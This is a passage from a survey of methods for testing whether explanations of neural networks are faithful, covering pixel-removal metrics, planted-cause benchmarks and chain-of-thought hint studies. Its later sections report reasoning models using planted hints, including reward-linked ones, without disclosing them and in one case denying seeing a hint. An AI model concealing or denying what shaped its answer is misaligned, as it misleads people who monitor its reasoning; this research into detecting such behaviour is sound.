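Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, and random baselines help a great deal with mismatches between what is measured and what is claimed. Neither removes non-identifiability, where different explanations fit the same evidence, which the paper treats as the most fundamental problem. In its smallest example, a network copies an input of 0 or 1 to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. One explanation is that the answer travels through A, and another is that it travels through B. Both predict every output correctly, and they are equally simple, so a preference for simpler explanations can't decide between them.

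Forcing a unit to a chosen value can distinguish the two explanations, which more data of the same kind can't do. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which the explanation through B alone fails to predict. Forcing B to 1 refutes the explanation through A alone in the same way, so only an explanation that includes both units fits the results. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which changes would separate the candidate explanations. Until someone finds those changes, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of choosing one.

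## Tests that remove the inputs an explanation calls important

One way to test whether a saliency map marks the right pixels is to remove those pixels and run the network again. If they mattered, the network's score should fall faster than it does when the same number of pixels are removed at random. This is more direct than randomising the network's weights, which can show that the map depends on training but not that it marks the right pixels.

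### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) turned this idea into two measures that researchers still use, neither of which relies on human judgement. Deletion removes pixels in order of their score in the map, highest first, and records the probability the network gives its original answer after each step. A good map makes the probability drop early, so the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred picture and adds the pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area.

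Suppose a photograph has four regions. The classifier's score for "cow" is 0.1 when none of them is visible. Showing the grass adds 0.5, the cow adds 0.2, the sky adds 0.1 and a fence adds nothing. The table compares two maps with random removal, using the average of the five scores as the area.

| Order of removal | Score with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 regions removed | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
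| Grass, cow, sky, fence | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Random (average) | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cow, fence, sky, grass | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The map that puts the cow first would look more sensible to most people, but it does worse than random.

Real networks rarely add up regions like this. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, point out that a single ranking can give the best set of features at every size only if the best set of n features is always part of the best set of n + 1. Suppose grass alone gives a score of 0.6, the cow's head or legs alone give 0, and the head and legs together give 0.9. The best single region is the grass, but the best pair is the head and legs, so no single ranking can give the best set at both sizes.

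### Holes as a distribution shift

The main objection to these measures is that a photograph with holes is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because of the holes and not because the missing pixels mattered. Holes can also add misleading evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may look like a balloon to a classifier. They therefore used a blurred background for insertion. They used a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred patch contained.

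Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there.

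Comparing a map with random removal doesn't fully solve the problem. Removing the inputs one map marks may leave a single large hole, while another map may leave thousands of specks, and one pattern may affect a network's output less than the other. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) found that simple removal scores sometimes ranked completely random explanations above ones that matched a known right answer.

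### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues' solution was RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). They computed a map for every training and test image and replaced the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels ranked most important with the average colour. They then trained five ResNet-50s from scratch on each altered dataset. If the top-ranked pixels are the informative ones, these networks should do badly. The table gives their accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed, for ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes).

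| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

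The three basic methods did worse than random. The last two methods compute the gradient for 15 noisy copies of each picture. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both did far better than random, whereas plain SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients themselves, did not.

The basic methods did poorly partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed scores, which put the strongest evidence against a class at the bottom. When they squared the scores before ranking, all three methods did slightly better than random. They also state that the basic methods were worse than random at every level of removal, but their figures show guided backpropagation doing slightly better than random at 10% removal on all three datasets.

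### What the two kinds of score can support

A more basic objection to ROAR is that it measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the network that the map explains. Suppose a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, and a map correctly highlights the grass. A new network trained on pictures without the grass can learn to recognise the cow's shape instead. Accuracy then stays high, so the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ and that redundant information can hide an input's importance. They argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network.

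Their own test of ROAR on artificial data illustrates the difficulty. Each example has 16 features, given by

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label depends only on whether z is positive, η is noise shared between the features, and ε is separate noise for each one. The vector a is zero for 12 features, so only the other four contain information about the label. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and tested the worst possible ranking, which removes the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed high until all 12 were gone. They concluded that only ROAR had shown that the ranking was bad.

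However, those 12 features contain the shared noise η, and a linear model can use them to subtract that noise from the other four. The original model would therefore normally have relied on them, so the test without retraining gave the correct result for that model. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the other four features.

A removal score without retraining measures how much one network's output changes when particular pixels are replaced with a given value. It is evidence about what drove the network's answer to the intact picture only if the replacement removes information without adding any. A ROAR score measures how much a new network of the same design can still learn from the remaining pixels, so it supports a claim about the data. Someone who wants to know whether a particular classifier uses a shortcut needs evidence about that network, which a score without retraining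 can provide.

### Filling the holes plausibly

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another fault in ROAR: the shape of the holes can reveal the answer. If the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, a good map marks the object, so the hole appears on the object's side and a retrained network can answer from the hole's position. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained on the masks alone, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

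They describe the leak with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered picture, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is what the mask reveals about the class. The last term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the mask is visible in the picture, for example when every hole has the same colour.

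Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Adjacent removed pixels depend on one another, so ROAD solves the equations for all the removed pixels together. It then adds a little noise.

The next table shows how well different versions of the test agreed on the ranking of eight attribution methods (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none).

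| Versions compared | Constant colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it now made little difference to the ranking. Without it, ROAD tests the original network and takes 33 seconds to evaluate one method instead of about 65 minutes.

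The new way of filling in removed pixels changed some conclusions. When the most important pixels were removed first, the version of integrated gradients with plain SmoothGrad rose from last to first among the four tested. It beat the squared and variance versions, which Hooker and colleagues had found far better than the plain one on larger photographs.

Zheng and colleagues fine-tune the network once on pictures with random parts missing. When they then test explanations, they never remove a larger share of a picture than the network was fine-tuned to handle. The random masks can't leak the class, because they don't depend on any explanation. To check their measure, they added increasing amounts of randomness to good explanations, so that the correct order was known, and the measure recovered that order better than earlier ones. However, the score describes the fine-tuned copy rather than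 the original network.

### A bias towards blurred maps

Agreement between tests doesn't show that they are right, because they may share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two random rankings of pixels in photographs of birds. Retrained networks were still 62% accurate after 90% of the pixels were removed as scattered dots, but only 5% accurate when the same area was removed as one rectangle. Neither ranking contains any information about the network, but ROAR would rate the rectangular one as far better.

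They then blurred ordinary saliency maps before running the tests. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. The blurred maps may have been better explanations, because gradient maps are very noisy and averaging noisy measurements can give a better estimate without adding information. The rectangle is clearer evidence that the shape of the removed area affects the score by itself. This effect may account for part of VarGrad's and SmoothGrad-Squared's success, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

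### How reliable the scores are

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked whether removal scores give consistent results, as psychologists do with personality tests. They used one CIFAR-10 classifier, four attribution methods and an edge detector. Scores varied widely between pictures. Gradient times input ranked first when they replaced the most important pixels with the average colour, but SHAP ranked first when they used random colours.

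Removing the least important pixels first reversed the ranking, putting the edge detector among the best methods. Edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of even colour, and filling those areas with an average colour removes little information.

Tomsett and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if a score ranks the methods in the same order for every picture and 0 if the order is random. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. An average score over a dataset is therefore a poor guide to which method gives the best map for a particular picture. They tested only one network and task, so they conclude only that the scores can be unreliable.

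The choice of cut-off can also change how methods rank. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on 500 images of skin lesions by keeping only the parts of each map above a threshold and measuring their overlap with the lesion. LIME rose from fourth at a threshold of 0.3 to first at 0.7 because the other methods' scores fell while its own stayed the same. Aksoy recommends averaging over many thresholds. Overlap with the lesion measures plausibility, not faithfulness, but removal tests involve a similar choice of how many pixels to remove.

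The same problem arises with text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that removal tests for language models can be unfair to some attribution methods, because methods spread their importance scores differently and so the test destroys more of the input for some methods than for others. It proposes correcting for how much of the input the test is expected to destroy.

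The ranking of methods can be more stable when their scores differ widely. Møller and colleagues trained a network, Ra-NEM, to produce maps that maximise insertion area minus deletion area. On one classifier, they compared it with integrated gradients and RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, which averages random masks weighted by the classifier's score for each masked picture. Changing what replaced the removed pixels changed the scores but left the methods in the same order.

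| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Black | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

Ra-NEM's high scores are weak evidence that its maps are faithful, because it was trained to increase those scores. Even with this training, it ranked only fifth on VGG16, one of the four classifiers in the study.

### A breast MRI case

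Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how these choices affect a medical application. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a transformer on 792 samples and tested seven kinds of saliency map on 116. The classifier was only 57% accurate, which limits its medical use. The maps can still be tested for faithfulness, because a faithful map should also show what drives a wrong answer.

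They removed patches of the scans in four ways: replacing them with black, with white or with the darkest value in each scan, or using attention masking, which blocks the transformer's attention to a patch so that the patch plays no part in the calculation. The black and white values were far outside the range of the real scans. The table gives deletion areas for random removal and the two best methods. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights across layers with gradients for a chosen class.

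| Replacement | Random | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The change in the random baseline is more important than the change in the order of the best two methods. With black patches, even random removal quickly destroyed the classifier's confidence, so good maps looked hardly better than chance. Poolpol and colleagues emphasise the change in order, but the differences between those two methods are well within the margins of error. They prefer attention masking because it adds no artificial values and separates the methods more clearly.

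They also found that some comparisons between methods were unfair. Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each class, whereas a raw attention map is the same for every class. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than last-layer attention's 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage had come from being given the class to explain. They therefore recommend comparing class-specific maps only with one another.

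How the maps looked was a poor guide to their scores. In the malignant case that Poolpol and colleagues display, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, yet their scores differed substantially. In a case with no lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had similar scores but noticeably different maps. A radiologist therefore couldn't choose the most faithful method by checking which maps mark the tumour.

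## Tests that plant a known cause

Removal scores are hard to check because nobody knows in advance what caused a real network's answer. Experimenters can avoid this problem by building the cause into the data. Suppose they relabel every photograph by tossing a coin, and add a small tag to the corner of each photograph whose toss came up heads. Cows and grass no longer predict the label, so a network that correctly labels new photographs prepared the same way must be using the tag, and a saliency map that leaves out the tag is wrong. Researchers call the known cause a ground-truth explanation.

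The coin toss is essential because, if the experimenters added a tag to every photograph of a cow, both the tag and the cow would predict the label perfectly, and the network could use either. The feature that determines the label can therefore differ from the feature the network uses, and an explanation of the network should identify the one it uses. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found that an earlier benchmark had confused the two. The benchmark used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. Its designers took the background to be the right explanation, but a network trained on those pictures could do well using the background, the animal or both.

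### Artefacts in bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise, then altered the photographs according to the new labels. A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5 that is 50%, and such a network has about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 60% of 200 test photographs right.

The researchers trained 100 networks, each on two easily confused bird species and one kind of alteration: a watermark, blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. For the 70 networks that passed 95% accuracy, they measured how much of each map's total score fell inside the region the alteration could affect. They counted the place where a watermark would have been even in pictures without one, because a network can also use the watermark's absence.

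SHAP did best of the five methods, ahead of the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME. On average it put 69% of the score in regions that covered 40% of the picture, while a random map would put 40% there. It worked best on watermarks, and better on conspicuous ones than on faint ones, although people are more likely to need help with the faint ones. The methods also tended to detect a watermark's presence better than its absence, so a map could mislead someone about why a network gave a negative answer.

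Zhou and colleagues expected a correct map to put nearly 100% of its score in the altered region. That may be too strict for some alterations. A network can detect a brightened patch by comparing it with its surroundings, in which case it also uses pixels outside the patch. This objection is weaker for watermarks, which a network can recognise without using the surrounding pixels.

They also tried values of r above 0.5, so that the bird's appearance was again some help. The right division of credit is then less obvious, but Shapley values give a limit. Let a(M) be the accuracy possible with the altered region alone, a(O) with the rest of the picture alone, a(M, O) with both and a(∅) with neither. The altered region's share of the credit is

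v(M) = ½ [a(M) − a(∅) + a(M, O) − a(O)]

For a perfect network, a(M) and a(M, O) are 1, a(∅) is 0.5 and a(O) is at most r. Dividing v(M) by the total credit of 0.5 gives a share of at least 1.5 − r, so the altered region should get at least 70% when r = 0.8. As r rose, SHAP's scores fell for watermarks, as they should, but not for the other alterations, even though SHAP estimates Shapley values. The comparison isn't exact, since SHAP divides up one output and this formula divides up accuracy.

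The same design works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. A recurrent network with attention learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. They made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than chance. When the researchers retrained the network on such reviews, the pattern of attention changed greatly from run to run. One likely reason is that the network had already mixed information from neighbouring words before it applied attention, so a high weight on one word may reflect information from another.

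Rationale models, in which one part selects words and another classifies the review from those words alone, did much better. Nearly all of them selected the articles almost perfectly. In a harder test, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and the models sometimes also selected uninformative articles from the other half.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

People most need an explanation when they don't know what is wrong with a model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations in this situation, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They made one class recognisable by a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network had learned this shortcut, they added the signal to pictures that the network had assigned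 to other classes. If the network then assigned more than 85% of these pictures to the class linked to the signal, they counted it as relying on the signal. If fewer than 10% changed in this way, for every class and every signal, they counted the network as normal.

They then compared each saliency map of a tagged picture with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table gives the similarity (SSIM) for networks that relied on the tag and for normal ones. Scores of 0.5 to 0.7 mean moderate similarity, and those above 0.75 mean high.

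| Method | Hand X-rays, relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods marked the tag when the network relied on it. Guided backpropagation did this best, although it had done very badly in the randomisation tests. But all four methods also marked the tag when the network was normal. On the dog photographs, the gradient's maps were closer to the ideal for the normal network than for the one with the shortcut, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence of a fault. Some of these false alarms may be partly correct, because a tag can shift a network's scores slightly without changing its answer.

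Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes without raising false alarms for normal networks. Neither TCAV nor any attribution method reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers were looking for it.

To simulate a user who suspects nothing, they compared the two kinds of network on pictures without the signal, and concluded that none of the methods could reliably reveal the problem. A faithful map could hardly do so, since it can't highlight a signal that isn't in the picture. The failure is weak evidence about whether the maps are faithful, but it does show that someone has to look at pictures that contain the signal. The two networks' maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four attribution methods. But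 two normal networks might differ as much, and a user who has only one network can't make this comparison.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on unknown signals, and argues that some types may be effective. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, however, participants who were not warned about the shortcut did not conclusively reject the faulty networks with any of the methods.

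The methods thus work best on visible signals that the user already suspects. Zhou and colleagues point out that the user can measure the effect of such a signal directly by running the model on pairs of pictures with and without it. An attribution can still help the user find a signal to test, provided some of the pictures they inspect contain it.

### Two benchmarks from 2026

Newer benchmarks generate the whole picture instead of altering a photograph. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, May 2026) placed circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The networks had to identify which of these six classes the shape belonged to. All six had the same range of backgrounds, so the background gave no clue to the class. The networks were about 99% accurate.

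They mainly aimed to rank the scores used to judge maps when no ground truth is available. They made maps with ten attribution methods on four networks, measured how closely each map matched the true shape, and checked which scores agreed best with that measurement. Average Drop, a popular score, came last. It measures how much confidence the network loses when given only the highlighted parts of a picture, so a map that highlights everything gets a perfect result. A map with the value 0.5 at every pixel but two did about as well as real maps.

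The score that agreed best was their own, ARCC, which combines three others:

ARCC = 3 ÷ (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD)

Coherency is high if the method gives a similar map after the unimportant parts of the picture are hidden. Complexity is the share of the picture that the map highlights. ROAD is the removal score measured after filling the holes with an average of their neighbours. ARCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, ROAD and one minus complexity, so one low value among these three pulls down the whole score. With 0.9 for coherency, 0.2 for complexity and 0.3 for ROAD, ARCC is only 0.53.

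The test favoured ARCC, because ARCC rewards compact maps and many of the planted shapes are small. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds made by another team, ARCC did no better than ROAD alone. A network may also not rely on the whole planted shape. It might recognise a triangle from one corner, and a faithful map of that corner would then score poorly for leaving out the rest.

Domeniconi and colleagues ranked the attribution methods only on ordinary ImageNet photographs, using ARCC. Before they applied their refinement, DeepLIFT came first on one network, ScoreCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) on a second and LayerCAM on the remaining two.

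*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) avoids the problem of the triangle's corner by taking the ground truth from the model's behaviour. Each bird in the FunnyBirds dataset has a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body. The correct score for a part is how much the network's output falls when the experimenters remove that part, which is called its occlusion score. Removing parts would normally create pictures unfamiliar to the network, but the FunnyBirds training data includes birds with missing parts. The ground truth also remains valid when the network's prediction is wrong.

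They used black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, then turned each outline into a time series by recording the distance from the bird's centre to each point along its edge. A third task used tables with three numerical features. The next table gives the overlap between each method's scores and the ground truth, where 1 is a perfect match. A dash means they did not test the method on that task.

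| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| T-SHAP, better version | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

No method was best everywhere, and the ranking on silhouettes is not meaningful, because results varied far more between pictures than between methods. On a second measure, which tests whether a map separates relevant pixels from irrelevant ones, LIME scored highest on the silhouettes with 0.93, while the gradient scored 0.50, no better than chance. LIME and KernelSHAP first divide a picture into regions. These regions separated the birds from the background, but the two methods did not give the most credit to the right parts of the bird.

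The gradient was bound to score well on the tables because the ground truth was the change in output when a feature fell by 0.01. For such a small step, the change is almost exactly 0.01 times the gradient. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients measure something different, the effect of moving a feature all the way from zero. On the bird tasks, the ground truth has a known weakness of occlusion. If either the wings or the tail is enough for the network to recognise a bird, both get a score of zero. Even a ground truth taken from the model therefore depends on which change to the input is measured.

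### Explanations that language models write

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Saliency tests don't apply directly to these explanations, because an explanation may contain words that are not in the input. Researchers can still plant a cause and check whether the explanation mentions it.

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words into a question until a model's answer changed. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence described a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the second was "A tall person in a suit". The model correctly answered "neither", because not all men are tall. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the model answered "contradiction" and explained that "a man is not a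 tall person". The explanation did not mention "blue", the word that had changed the answer.

They tested four versions of T5, a small language model by present standards, on three datasets. For 61–67% of the questions in the dataset with the suits, they found an insertion that changed the answer, and in about half of these cases the new explanation left out the inserted words. Up to 37% of all test questions in this dataset had such an unfaithful explanation, compared with up to 52% in a second dataset and 59% in a third.

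These percentages do not estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in general. Trying more insertions for each question would find more failures. An inserted word might also work indirectly, by making the model rely on another part of the sentence, which the explanation might describe correctly. Atanasova and colleagues assume this is rare but did not test it.

Their second test checks whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the answer. In one task, the model had to pick which of two sentences contradicts common sense. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", it picked the second and explained, "Monkeys have short necks." When the researchers replaced the sentence about giraffes with this explanation, the model picked its own explanation as the sentence that contradicts common sense. This happened for 23–40% of the questions, depending on the model version.

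### Hints and reasoning models

Later work mostly studies chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) explains that a model's real reasoning may be too complex to determine, so researchers plant cues that influence the answer and check whether the model describes this influence. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples whose right answers followed a positional pattern, or an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these features systematically changed the models' answers on a range of reasoning tasks, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

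In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. The Anthropic team also trained models with reinforcement learning in settings where hints led to rewards. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that used a hint but denied seeing one.

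Young's own measurements, from March 2026, cover 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions on academic subjects, once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the written reasoning depended on the hint. By this measure, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The acknowledgement rate had almost no relation to model size.

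The rates depended heavily on the hint, and also on the judging method. Young's second method counted any reasoning that contained a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in a previous conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
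| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion moves from second-lowest to highest. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often, in the judge's view, their reasoning did not rely on the professor's opinion. Whether that counts as an honest report depends on how much a model must disclose about what influenced its answer.

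DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. So no single figure can serve as the rate at which a model discloses what influenced it. Even within one set of 445 logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

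Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. Young's sixth hint, which only reordered the options, rarely worked, but the answer still moved to the target in 186 cases. If ordinary instability in the answers caused about as many switches with each of the other hints, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row of the table. Reasoning that doesn't mention the hint would then be accurate in those cases.

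Newer designs reduce this problem. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and counts only changes to the wrong answer the hint suggests, which the model is unlikely to produce by chance. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) samples up to 500 answers per question with and without each hint, to compare how often the model gives the hinted answer in each condition.

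People who see only a model's final answer learn much less than those who can read its reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces from the models Young tested, but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the reasoning traces and none of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

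### What an unmentioned hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any readable account leaves out most of a network's computation, so reasoning that omits the hint may still describe other things that affected the answer.

In their own hint test on three small language models, at least 80% of the reasoning did not mention the hint. They then ran other tests on those cases. One test replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and the rate reached up to 60%. Another test trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of the reasoning they could test this way contained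 a step that mattered.

Their most informative experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer, given a question and a piece of written reasoning. Then

direct effect = p(with hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

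where "hinted reasoning" is what the model wrote after seeing the hint, without mentioning it. Suppose the probability is 0.10 with neither change, 0.35 with only the hint added and 0.40 with only the reasoning replaced. The direct effect is then 0.25 and the indirect effect 0.30. For the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets. The reasoning was therefore not just a justification added after the model had settled on its answer. When the prompt stated the answer in metadata, the direct effect was usually larger, and more of the reasoning was probably added justification.

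This establishes that the reasoning affects the answer, but not that it reveals why the model gave that answer. A model could process the professor's opinion, write a one-sided argument for the same answer and then be influenced by that argument. The indirect effect would be large, but a reader would not know that the professor's opinion was involved. That omission is serious for anyone who wants to know whether a model defers to authority, even if every sentence in the argument affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava accept that hint tests measure whether the reasoning reports such influences, but they object to treating this as the whole of faithfulness.

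They also sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. With n samples that gave the hinted answer, c of which mentioned the hint, the estimate for one question is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. For the professor's opinion, the average rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for one model, though it stayed below 0.5 for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, since more attempts bring out what a single one leaves out. But a mention rate of just 13% per sample is enough to give a 90% chance of at least one mention in 16, and a user normally reads only one. For the other two hints the curves stayed nearly flat, which they see as evidence that the measure doesn't rise automatically. A very low mention rate would also give a flat curve.

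The model they used to detect mentions was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the first two tests using only reasoning that contained no words from the hint, and the conclusions held.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the opposing position. According to Zaman and Srivastava, an earlier version accepts that written reasoning is useful for communication and for monitoring models, but warns against relying on it without further checks, including causal tests of what happens inside the model. Both sides recommend causal tests, so they disagree less than their titles suggest.

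Another reply is that hint tests use the wrong kind of problem. A model can copy a hinted letter without any reasoning, so it doesn't have to mention the hint in its text. When a problem is too hard to solve without writing, the model has to work through the calculation in the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. This fits Sinha and colleagues' results on running totals, where models could add only a few numbers in a turn without written reasoning.

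A model that needs to write something down may still write steps that are unnecessary or unreadable. Dziri and colleagues found correct products after faulty working, and Pruthi and colleagues' small transformers wrote wrong intermediate results before right answers. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. The reply is strongest for long calculations that the model has been shown to be unable to do without written steps. It is weakest for short multiple-choice questions and matters of opinion, where a bias can affect the answer without any written steps.

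### From planted causes to natural ones

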